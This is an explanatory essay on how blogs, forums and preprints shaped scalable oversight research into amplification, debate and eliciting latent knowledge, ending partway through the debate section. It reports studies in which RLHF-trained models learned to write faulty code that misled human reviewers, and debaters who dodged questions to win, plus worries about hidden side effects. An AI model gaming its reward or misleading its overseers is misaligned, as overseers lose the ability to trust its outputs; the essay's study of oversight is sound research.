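# How forums, blogs and podcasts shaped which scalable oversight proposals were pursued

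## The problem of supervising stronger AI systems, and where it was discussed

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot reliably judge unaided. Dario Amodei and colleagues used the phrase in 2016 for the problem of training an AI system well with limited human attention, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) recount in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, shifted the emphasis from supervisors' limited attention to their limited ability, since the AI system may be better than they are at most of what the task requires.

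The best-known proposals for supervising stronger AI systems are amplification, debate and eliciting latent knowledge. Researchers set them out or developed them in blog posts, forum threads, shared documents and preprints, and conferences took them up afterwards. Much of the field's early direction therefore took shape without peer review. This may have affected which ideas researchers pursued, and the ideas that won attention were not necessarily the better ones.

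### Why human ratings stop working

Developers train chatbots largely on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a chatbot's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and the developer then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score highly with the reward model. People don't have to write the ideal answer, but they must still be able to recognise one.

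That can fail even with a small program. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir". A rater who tries one permitted file and one forbidden file will see it behave correctly. But the function also opens files in a different folder called "/safedir_private", because that path starts with the same characters. It also allows access through a symbolic link (an entry inside the permitted folder that points somewhere else). *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) used this example to show what an AI reviewer can catch. If a human rater misses the flaw and gives the program a high score, the reward model learns to score similar programs highly, and training produces more of them.

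*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this argument in an experiment. The paper distinguishes three rewards: $R^*$, whether the output is actually correct; $R^{\text{human}}$, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct; and $R^{\text{train}}$, the easily computed score used in training. The worry is that training raises $R^{\text{train}}$ and $R^{\text{human}}$ while $R^*$ stays the same. For programming problems, $R^{\text{train}}$ was a stand-in for a hurried reviewer. A program scored 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because a pilot study had found that reviewers mostly wrote only two or three simple tests.

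After training, reviewers approved 14.3 percentage points more of the model's programs, though the programs were barely more often correct. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, reviewers approved 47.9% of the faulty programs, up from 29.6%. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the extra mistakes weren't due to less effort. The programs had become harder to read, and the wrong ones often passed every test the reviewer thought of.

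The study was small, with ten students, ten minutes per program, and a model with 7 billion parameters, which was modest even in 2024. The training signal was also an imitation of human ratings, although it agreed with the reviewers almost as well as they agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63). A comparison run makes the result fairly convincing. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness, the model improved at the task and its errors misled people far less often, so the fault lay in the reward rather than in reinforcement learning itself.

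Reviewers who are more experienced than students and have more than ten minutes also miss bugs. In the study by McAleese and colleagues, AI critics caught substantially more bugs than paid contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around fifty minutes on each example. Other contractors had planted the bugs, which were deliberately subtle, so the gap probably overstates how much reviewers usually miss. Another weakness is that people are more likely to defer to a system when they believe it knows more than they do, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, and scalable oversight is meant for exactly this situation.

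By 2026, the scarcity of human review had also become a problem again. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume to overwhelm human reviewers long before the code becomes too difficult for experts to review.

Each of the three proposals is meant to help the weaker party supervise the stronger one. Amplification splits a hard question into easier ones for AI assistants, combines their answers, and trains a model to imitate the result. For the file-opening function, one assistant might examine how the program compares addresses and another what it does with symbolic links, so the person only has to judge small pieces.

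In debate, two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, and the judge's verdict is the training signal. The hope is that the judge can recognise a flaw in one system's argument once the other points it out, even if the judge would never have found it alone.

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows rather than what a human would believe. For example, if a model has in some sense detected a security flaw in a program it wrote, it should report it, even if the reviewer would have accepted that the program was safe.

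### Blogs and forums, preprints, conferences

An informal venue is a blog, forum, newsletter, podcast or shared document where no editor decides whether to accept a contribution. On a personal blog, the author is also the publisher. LessWrong, the web forum of the rationalist community (a movement interested in improving human reasoning), is open to a much wider public. It became a gathering place for many alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what humans intend.

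The Alignment Forum is a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. The LessWrong team opened a test version on 10 July 2018 and launched the site on 29 October, replacing an Agent Foundations Forum that dated from about 2015, according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. Its founders considered creating a journal instead. The site's 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, grants that journals or conferences may once have been the best way to get researchers talking to each other, but argues that a forum now does better because publication is immediate, links are easy to share and many readers rate the quality of each post. The FAQ calls these ratings "peer review", and its quotation marks are appropriate because an upvote doesn't show what the voter checked.

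The Forum controls what appears on it mainly by limiting membership. According to the 2021 FAQ, it had 50 to 100 members, who could post and comment without review and could promote other people's writing from LessWrong to the Forum. Working on alignment professionally does not qualify someone for membership. The recommended route is to write a lot of good material on LessWrong, have members promote it, and wait until several of them are keen to see more. Non-members can also have their LessWrong posts promoted or, since August 2021, submit a piece directly and wait a few days for a decision. The LessWrong team runs the site, and a board that includes representatives of major alignment organisations oversees the big decisions.

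It is less clear how this worked from day to day. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a moderator described a period when nobody was actively promoting posts or adding members. The moderator planned to read through a candidate's comments and ask "would I reliably promote content like this?", and admitted that the qualities in question were hard to put into words. Another LessWrong thread is titled *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*. The Forum is therefore an informal venue only in a qualified sense. It mostly screens people rather than individual posts, and those it admits can publish without asking anyone.

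Preprints, the middle group, are papers that their authors post publicly, usually on the server arXiv, before peer review or without it. Volunteer moderators at arXiv check that a submission is scholarly and belongs in the subject area, but they do not referee it. Since October 2025, under the policy in *Attention Authors* (2025), the computer science section has taken survey articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. The early history of scalable oversight predates this restriction.

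Peer-reviewed venues accept papers after experts have assessed them. In machine learning the important venues are conferences, and NeurIPS is among the largest. According to its *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026), authors submit an anonymous paper of at most nine pages, reviewers assess it, and the authors reply. The reviewers then confer with an area chair, a more senior researcher, who decides with a senior area chair whether to accept the paper. Chairs rarely overrule a unanimous panel, but most papers don't have one, and NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) tells area chairs that their way of weighing the reviews "largely determines our program". In 2025 the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, or 24.52%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

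Conference reviewers thus try to judge a paper without knowing who wrote it, whereas the Forum mostly vets people and then leaves their posts unreviewed. Conferences also favour papers that already have some results. The 2026 category closest to an early oversight proposal is "Concept & Feasibility", which is for risky ideas that could prove very valuable. Even this category asks for preliminary results, and the bar is high, according to the handbook. Blogs don't ask for results, so it is easier to publish ideas there that nobody can test yet, as well as ideas that are wrong.

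Preprints complicate the contrast between forums and journals. A preprint can have the same layout, the same authors and eventually the same text as a conference paper, but it is still not peer-reviewed. If a research team takes up an idea from a preprint the week it appears, referees have had no more role than if the idea had come from a blog. In one respect arXiv is more open than the Forum, since it often accepts papers from researchers whom the Forum would not admit as members. The same work can also pass through all three groups. NeurIPS allows authors to post signed preprints while their anonymous submission is under review, and a reviewer who comes across one by chance may continue reviewing. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety research group FAR.AI, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that people have usually already seen a conference's big papers on Twitter.

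People who use these venues also disagree about them. In 2026 a group with close ties to the forums started the peer-reviewed Alignment Journal. Its first announcement, *An alignment journal coming soon*, granted that forums and preprint servers avoid the delays and gaps in coverage of academic review. But it argued that they generally do so at the expense of quality certification and legitimacy, and that trends and hype can misdirect attention. This is the opinion of a group promoting its own journal, and it offered no measurements, but it is close to the reverse of the case the Forum's founders made eight years earlier. The journal itself still requires a public, signed preprint of every paper, except for types of paper that preprint servers refuse, according to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*.

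### Uptake and merit

Judging whether the venues picked well requires separating the attention a proposal received from its quality. Uptake is later work on a proposal, measured by papers, citations, staff or money. It shows that people were interested, but not that they were right or that anyone uses the result. In late 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading laboratory running a scalable oversight protocol in production.

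Judging a proposal's quality requires two measures, because a reasonable choice can still turn out badly. Merit when chosen is how strong the arguments and evidence for the proposal were when people committed to it, and merit when tested is how well it did in later proofs and experiments. If an idea had excellent arguments behind it in 2018 but poor results in 2024, the forum that spread it may still have worked well. Similarly, a good result in 2024 doesn't vindicate people who backed the idea for bad reasons.

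For the first few years, people had little except argument by which to judge the proposals. As late as 2022, Bowman and colleagues listed many promising proposals, including debate, but reported that relatively little empirical work had been done on any of them. Experiments need staff and money, so most of the proposals that people neglected have no results, good or bad, to compare with those of the favourites.

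### Separating the venue from the author

If a laboratory starts a project on an idea that first appeared on a blog, the blog may have persuaded the laboratory to start it. Or the blogger may have worked there, and would have started the same project after publishing the idea in a journal or not publishing it at all. The effect of the venue is the difference between the uptake the idea got and the uptake it would have got if the same person, in the same job, had put it somewhere else. Nobody can observe what that other uptake would have been, and it is unusually hard to estimate in this field.

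Paul Christiano is the clearest case of someone whose ideas could reach a funder or a laboratory in several ways besides blog posts. He worked on amplification, debate and ELK, and wrote about alignment on his own blog. He was also one of the originators of RLHF at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Transformer reports that he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which is a major funder of AI safety work and the main funder of Transformer. The marriage gave his ideas another possible route to a funder, though it is no evidence that anyone steered a grant.

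Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the early debate papers, has a similar record. He led teams at OpenAI and then DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. Both men now sit on the advisory board of the Alignment Journal, though advisers do not normally handle papers, according to the journal's announcement of its personnel and scope.

The writing was also concentrated among a few people. For *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected the field's output on the Alignment Forum and arXiv up to 2022. Most researchers had written fewer than five pieces, but six, including Christiano, had written more than 60. With so few prolific authors, a difference between venues may just be a difference between two or three people.

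The Forum's membership rules may also make it look more influential than it was. Members are people whose work other members already wanted to read, so an idea may have done well there because its author had a reputation beforehand.

A comparison can also underestimate a blog's influence. If a widely read blog helped its author get a job at a laboratory or a hearing from a funder, some of the blog's influence came through that job or hearing. Comparing only people with equally good jobs would leave out the influence that came through the job.

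For some researchers, the public venue may have hardly mattered. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reported the reasons that safety researchers outside academia gave him for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues. One, as Transformer quotes it, was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Where that was true, a blog post may have done little more than record what colleagues had already agreed in private. We could learn more from cases where the author's influence can be separated from the venue's, such as an outsider whose forum thread changed a laboratory's plans, or a well-placed researcher whose idea got nowhere until a conference accepted it.

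## Amplification: from a personal blog to laboratory experiments

Paul Christiano first developed amplification in posts on his personal blog, ai-alignment.com, from the mid-2010s. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) reported the first experiments in October 2018. Christiano was working at OpenAI by then, so we can't tell from this case whether a laboratory would have taken the idea from a stranger's blog. But most of the posts, objections and experiments are dated, so we can see how much existed before the preprint and who had already acted on it.

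### Splitting questions and training on the answers

Amplification trains an AI system, X, with help from a person, H. In the amplify step, H receives a question that is too hard to answer alone, thinks of useful subquestions, puts each one to a copy of X, and uses the replies to answer the original question. Christiano and colleagues write $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ for this team of one person and several copies. In the distil step, they train X to predict the team's answer straight from the question. The improved X makes a better assistant, so H can lead a better team, and the cycle repeats:

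$$X_{n+1} = \mathrm{Distil}\big(\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X_n)\big)$$

At first X answers at random and H gets no useful help, so X learns to answer only the questions that H can answer alone. H can then use those answers to solve slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer next. The team only has to do somewhat better than a single copy of X. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, X can still learn from them.

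The longest example in the preprint is a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. People's snap judgments may be poor, and waiting to see how a design works out would take about ten years. So H splits the question, and H or copies of X split the parts again:

- Which design is better?
  - How useful is each design?
    - Which routes and passengers would it serve well or badly?
    - How many people could it carry, and how many would use it?
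    - How often would it run late or break down?
  - What would each design cost in total?
    - What did comparable projects cost to build?
    - What would maintenance cost over time?
    - How should the city weigh costs now against costs later?
  - What could go wrong with each design?

Suppose the copies at the lowest level estimate that design A would cost $2 billion to build and $50 million a year to maintain, against $1.5 billion and $90 million for design B. Over forty years, A is $1.1 billion cheaper if the city doesn't discount future costs, but B is cheaper if it discounts them by 10% a year. Whoever combines the estimates therefore has to make a value judgment, and H then has to make another when weighing cost against usefulness and risk. Training teaches X to give the final verdict directly. In a later round, X may be able to say in one step which design costs less, and H can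 use that to help answer a larger question.

Christiano had described the ideal version of this process on 29 January 2016. In it, Hugh can consult a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". If each Hugh asks three questions, two levels of delegation take 13 Hughs and ten levels take 88,573, so nobody could run it with real people. HCH is meant to define what a person would conclude after an enormous amount of careful, delegated thought, and a system trained by amplification would approximate it. Christiano considered HCH his best way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, but he said that it had plenty of problems and that he didn't know whether versions people could build would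 be as capable as the AI systems inside them.

*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (October 2017) compared the method to DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo Zero uses a neural network to guide a search through possible moves, then trains the network to predict what the search found. The search corresponds to the amplify step. The comparison made the idea look more practical, since this kind of training had already produced a superhuman Go player. But the rules of Go determine who won, while amplification has no such outside check. Its only standard for a good answer is how H splits questions and combines the replies.

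### The objections of spring 2018

In *Prize for probable problems*, a LessWrong post from the spring of 2018, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. The first possible dealbreaker he listed was that some important kinds of thinking might be too big for an AI to learn safely from a person, and also impossible to split up safely. One commenter gave the example of creative insight, where a solution comes to mind after months of thought and the thinker can't say how.

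The best-known critique came from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had worked on AI alignment for years. He wrote *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* on 16 March 2018, and MIRI (2018) published it on its blog on 19 May with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning. He imagined a bureaucracy of people who each work for one day, see only their own small task, and are clever enough to learn algebra in that day. He asked whether they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that depends on calculus. He could see how they might do it by carrying out the steps of a program that none of them understood. But then their good intentions would not affect what the program did, because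 nobody would know what it was for.

Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming good parts make a good whole. In his view, AI systems become misaligned because something in them is optimizing for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that didn't have this problem, combine them in ways that added ability without introducing it, and repeat. He conceded that amplification fails if the added ability can only come from dangerous optimization. He thought they disagreed about "the decomposability of cognitive work", and proposed finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and running the experiment. This was a sensible research plan but a weaker defence of the proposal, because success on simple tasks wouldn't show whether the hardest ones also decompose.

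Yudkowsky's other major objection concerned the distil step. Suppose a developer trains an AI to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to check that a program solves the cube, but much harder to check that it doesn't also use the computer's memory to send out a radio signal. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, since it would do only what the person would do. Yudkowsky found this idea exciting, but argued that an AI able to imitate people so exactly would already be dangerously powerful, and that a rougher imitation might no longer be guaranteed to act as the person would.

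Christiano agreed that exact imitation wasn't plausible. He hoped instead that a smarter overseer, with some view of the weaker system's internal workings, could detect hidden side effects, and that other techniques could prevent rare catastrophic failures. He considered both problems hard, and wrote that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if either proved impossible. So even if every question could be decomposed, amplification would still have depended on solving these two open problems.

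Yudkowsky concluded that amplification didn't work in its present state, but he still recommended "throwing as much money at Paul as he says he can use", because he thought ideas that directly addressed part of the alignment problem were rare. Support for amplification in 2018 therefore didn't always depend on expecting it to succeed.

Three entrants shared the prize. Wei Dai received $5,000 for arguing that corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction) would be hard to teach in small pieces. Eric Langlois received $3,000 for arguing that limiting what each assistant reads may protect that assistant from a malicious input, but the assistants together could still end up running whatever program the input describes. William Saunders, who posted as William_S, received $2,000 for explaining a design constraint that would make people less optimistic about the scheme.

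Forum criticism changed the proposal. Christiano wrote in the prize thread that an earlier comment had forced him to lower his goals for making amplified systems resistant to attack, though he believed the scheme was still viable. He had both invented the proposal and judged the contest, so the result is better evidence of what he learned than of how serious the problems were.

Critics also had trouble working out exactly what Christiano was proposing. Yudkowsky complained of "a lot of free variables", and Christiano admitted that he hadn't stated his ideas clearly. Earlier drafts of *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, a forum guide that he eventually endorsed, contained serious errors that he asked the writer to correct. Blogging let Christiano publish the plan early, while it was still too vague for anyone to refute, whereas the preprint had to specify a particular version.

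### Five puzzles and no people

The version in the preprint answers questions about five kinds of puzzle. One is to find where an item ends up after a given number of steps under a permutation, a rule that sends each of 64 items to an item in the same set. For five steps, H asks X where the item will be after two steps, asks X where the resulting item will be after two more, and looks up the last step. The other puzzles are evaluating a chain of assignments, summing a function's values over a pattern of inputs, finding the shortest path through a network, and finding the root of a tree.

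In these experiments, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human H with a short program that split each kind of question. They trained a second model to imitate the program so that they could use the program less often. The program could look up simple facts about a puzzle, such as a single step of the permutation, and always received the right answer, but it relied on X for everything else. The puzzles grew from size 8 to size 64 as X improved.

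X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than an identical model trained on the correct answers, and needed about twice as much computation per question. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, whereas amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program. This matters because a person could supply thousands of examples but not tens of millions. The ratio probably overstates the method's advantage, though, since these puzzles split in simple, regular ways, and Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more examples.

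The results were evidence that the training process is stable. X was trained towards a target that changed whenever X did, and a mistake on an easy question could cause mistakes on the harder questions that depended on it, so training might easily have collapsed. But the experiments barely addressed the disputes of the previous spring. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". The experiments also didn't show whether a model could learn the messy ways in which people split questions, or how to choose a range of training questions wide enough to include all the subquestions. Yudkowsky's worry about hidden side effects couldn't be tested on a small model solving permutation puzzles.

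In OpenAI's announcement, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (22 October 2018), Christiano and Amodei said the idea was at a very early stage and that they planned to use human trainers later. When OpenAI began this work, the case for amplification rested on an argument and one encouraging result on toy problems, and several objections remained unanswered.

No conference appears to have accepted the preprint. In *Publications*, Christiano names conferences for several of his papers but not for this one. The computer science bibliography dblp lists it only as a preprint in its entry *Paul F. Christiano*, last updated in March 2025. It is unknown whether the team ever submitted it to a conference.

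### Recursive reward modelling and book summaries

In November 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a similar method, recursive reward modelling, also in a preprint. In this method, the AI assistants help a person judge an answer rather than produce one. For the file-opening function from the previous section, the assistants would look for security flaws, and the person would use their findings to score it. The rest works as in ordinary RLHF, and the resulting AI system can later help people judge larger programs.

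Christiano and colleagues had similarly suspected that in many important applications they would train X to maximize a reward learned from the team's judgments, instead of having X copy the team's answers. This lets X find solutions that nobody on the team could have produced, as long as the team can recognise them. But it also removes the protection that Yudkowsky liked in imitation, because training again rewards X for whatever looks good to the evaluators.

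OpenAI's most substantial application came in 2021, when Jeff Wu and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts at each level. At the higher levels they could work from the lower-level summaries without reading the book. In about 5% of cases the final summary matched the quality of one written by a person.

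This was a large step beyond the 2018 puzzles, because real people were supervising work on real texts. It was also a favourable case, since a book already comes in pieces and anyone who doubts a summary can read the book. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper about training strong models on weaker models' labels, OpenAI researchers later grouped the project with studies of people supervising existing models, which they said didn't address the core challenges of superhuman ones. The criticism is fair, but it would apply to almost every experiment researchers could run in 2021. Neither Christiano's list nor dblp gives a conference for the book paper.

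### Ought's experiments with people

Ought, a non-profit research laboratory, ran the most direct tests of whether people can reason in small pieces. It used the term factored cognition for answering a hard question by dividing the work among people or machines who don't see the whole problem. According to its July 2018 update, Ought had published a technical review of the subject in March and had since built two prototypes (Ought, 2018). It was already working on the idea seven months before the amplification preprint appeared.

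That autumn Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with a tool called Mosaic (Ought, 2018). Between seven and ten people took part each time, including staff from OpenAI and MIRI. In most sessions they answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, by splitting them into subquestions, usually with 90 seconds for each piece of work. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one or two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought was confident that its participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, but it suspected that it hadn't yet reached the hard part of factored cognition.

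In a second experiment, Relay, people worked on a mathematical programming puzzle for ten minutes and then passed their notes to the next person. They made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved four. This is weaker evidence against factored cognition than it appears, because some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone with unlimited time, and participants sometimes left bugs for the strangers who came after them. Ought described both experiments as exploratory and found factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

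Ought's next major study, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), measured success more carefully. It tested whether people who each saw one step of an argument could together tell true claims from false ones. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert, made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine the claim. Each judge then rated a single step, and the group accepted a claim only if every step seemed likely to be valid. Ought analysed 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments.

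| What the judges worked from | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations, split into steps | 91% | 42% | 69% |

These figures are less impressive than they look. Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, separately for each row, so that few false claims would get through. With other plausible rules, accuracy in the last row fell to 59% or 55%, little better than guessing. The results also gave no clear evidence that arguments with subclaims did better than those without, which was the most important comparison because amplification depends on deeper trees being able to do what shallow ones can't.

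One of the errors shows why splitting a text can fail. An expert falsely claimed that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and supported this with quotations calling the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. Anyone who read the whole review could tell, but the clues were scattered through it and no short quotation could carry them. Ought gave the general pattern in terms of probability. For a claim $S$, a quotation $q$ and the full text $t$,

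$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \quad\text{but}\quad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1.$$

Ought expected larger trees and rebuttals written as arguments to help, but it didn't try either in this study. It had already ended these experiments in late 2019 and begun building Elicit, at first a tool for forecasters, as it explained in *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought*. Elicit later became a research assistant.

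The change came partly because Ought's team had found choosing a good task about as hard as designing the method of splitting it up. When an experiment failed, they couldn't tell whether factored cognition had failed or the task was unsuitable. A product would supply tasks that people wanted done, along with quicker feedback. The team also believed Elicit could show that AI systems built from steps a person can inspect are competitive with systems trained end to end.

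The move did not refute amplification. Success in Ought's experiments would have been much stronger evidence than failure, since failure by a few volunteers in an hour is weak evidence about what thousands of trained AI assistants could do. But the experiments did not give the central assumption the support its backers had hoped for. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, had told LessWrong readers that the aim was to learn whether amplification, debate and related approaches were viable. A commenter under his notice asked what had happened and what it implied for such schemes.

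Ought kept working on decomposition, now with language models in place of the volunteers. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) described a way for a person to find the failing step in a chain of model calls and improve it, such as by splitting it further. The aim was now to keep the intermediate steps visible, whereas amplification trains X to answer directly and discards the steps.

### Before and after the preprint

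By October 2018 the blog had already described the training cycle, HCH and the comparison with AlphaGo Zero. LessWrong and MIRI's blog had published the main objections, and Ought had begun its experiments. The preprint added a precise algorithm and the first measurements, and gave other researchers a paper to cite.

Ought is the best evidence that the idea attracted work before any formal publication, but the blog may not have been the cause. Christiano was in touch with the people involved and promoted Ought himself, including on a podcast. Saunders won his share of the prize in the spring of 2018, visited Ought that September, and was first author of its 2020 study. The forum may have led him to Ought, but he might have gone there anyway.

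The Alignment Forum opened a week after OpenAI announced the preprint, so the Forum had no part in producing the preprint. Christiano's *Iterated Amplification* later gathered the scattered material there, arranging 22 posts and a preface into something like a textbook, with the preprint as one entry. HCH reached the Forum this way in November 2018, almost three years after it first appeared. The preprint's entry drew one comment, while the next entry, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, reposted in January 2019, drew 23. One reader called making the distil step safe the hardest challenge of the whole approach. The experiments had left that problem out, and Forum readers were still discussing it.

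Amplification also became part of other proposals. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), by Evan Hubinger, includes it in many of its proposals, usually together with some way of checking the trained model for hidden problems. Theorists adopted it without new evidence that questions can be broken into smaller ones.

Christiano appears to have moved on from amplification. Judging by their titles, none of the papers that dblp lists for him between 2022 and March 2025 is about it. Some newer work still mentions it. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, cite the 2018 preprint alongside recursive reward modelling as earlier research. Their own method has several weaker overseers score an AI agent's possible actions, and doesn't train a model on the answers of an amplified team. We can't tell from one paper how many groups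 still use amplification, especially since a laboratory that splits hard tasks among AI assistants may never call it that.

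## Debate: from a preprint to forum posts to conference papers

Debate came from the same OpenAI team as amplification. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) wrote in *AI safety via debate* that they found the idea while trying to understand amplification better. Their preprint appeared in May 2018, five months before the amplification preprint. We can follow one technical problem in debate from a preprint to a forum to a conference, and see what each venue added.

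### Two debaters and a judge

In the preprint's version of debate, two AI systems, usually called Alice and Bob, each state an answer to the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks whichever system gave the most true and useful information. After training, the developer can use the opening answer without running the debate.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the line of argument that the debaters consider decisive, not everything relevant to the choice.

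The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater trained to win should learn to tell the truth. Debate also requires less of people than amplification does, because the opponent has to find the mistake, while in amplification a person has to think of the subquestion that would expose it.

### What a simple judge can decide in theory

Irving and colleagues supported the claim with a result from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm, $H$, that runs in polynomial time, so its running time may grow like the square or cube of the question's length but doesn't double with every extra character.

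On its own, $H$ can settle only fairly easy questions. If Alice may give it a piece of evidence, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. If Bob may then reply, it can settle harder ones still. When the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, Alice is right if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1.$$

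In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until $H$ agrees with her. Formulas of this kind can express every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. So for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer if both debaters play perfectly.

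Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can decide a debate. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, so she claims four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob says the second number is wrong. Alice then splits that half, and Bob again points to the part with the false count. After four splits, Alice is claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge only has to check that number. For numbers of up to 100 digits, the same debate would take about 333 splits.

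But Bob had to know which half contained the lie. With 100-digit numbers, he would have to count far more primes than any computer could list. The theorem permits this because it puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only" and didn't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Bob's unlimited computing power still became the main problem for later theorists.

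### Recognising a digit from a few pixels

Their experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only four or six pixels of each picture. Two debaters saw the whole picture and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal to the judge. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar may change digit | Honest wins, liar commits to a digit |
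|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, the liar tried all nine wrong digits in separate games, and the honest player was counted as the winner only if it won every game. Making the liar commit to a digit in advance mattered a great deal, because otherwise it could change its answer to fit the pixels already revealed.

The experiment was very different from a debate between AI systems judged by a human. The debaters used no language and couldn't lie about a pixel. They were untrained and chose each move by searching through 10,000 simulated continuations, with full access to the judge. Some of the improvement over random pixels may also have come from having anyone choose informative pixels, rather than from debate itself. A comparison with an honest helper who had no opponent would have helped separate the two effects.

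Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could argue about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. They found it very hard to lie in informal games and left proper tests for later. In 2018, the case for debate consisted of a theorem about debaters with unlimited computing power, a toy experiment and some informal games. They acknowledged this in the preprint and discussed at length how debate might fail. For example, judges might believe whatever they want to hear, or an argument might combine many weak pieces of evidence that nobody can examine one at a time.

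Other people took up the idea quickly. Beth Barnes, then at the University of Cambridge, gave a seminar there called *AI Safety via Debate* on 9 May (Barnes, 2018), about a week after the preprint appeared. By the second half of 2019, she was one of the main researchers on debate at OpenAI. She had picked up the laboratory's public proposal from outside before working on it there, though she may also have had personal contacts with the team. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) offered an early formal model of when debate would reward honesty.

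### Icebergs and cross-examination

The OpenAI team tested debate on people because language models in 2019 couldn't argue well enough. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues reported the work on the Alignment Forum in *Writeup*. Human debaters stood in for expert AI systems, one defending the right answer to a physics puzzle and the other a wrong one. The judge didn't know enough physics to answer alone. One puzzle was about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts.

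The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They had first planned a more conventional comparison of judges' accuracy with and without a debate, but decided that if honesty had a built-in advantage, the honest debater should win almost every time. The higher target also let them find faults after a few debates instead of collecting hundreds of judgments.

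Free-form debates fell short of the goal, even with very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on each. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or kept steering the conversation back to a stronger point. As the team closed one loophole, debaters found another. Barnes and Christiano listed the main loopholes in *Debate update*, a second forum post, which later papers date to 2020.

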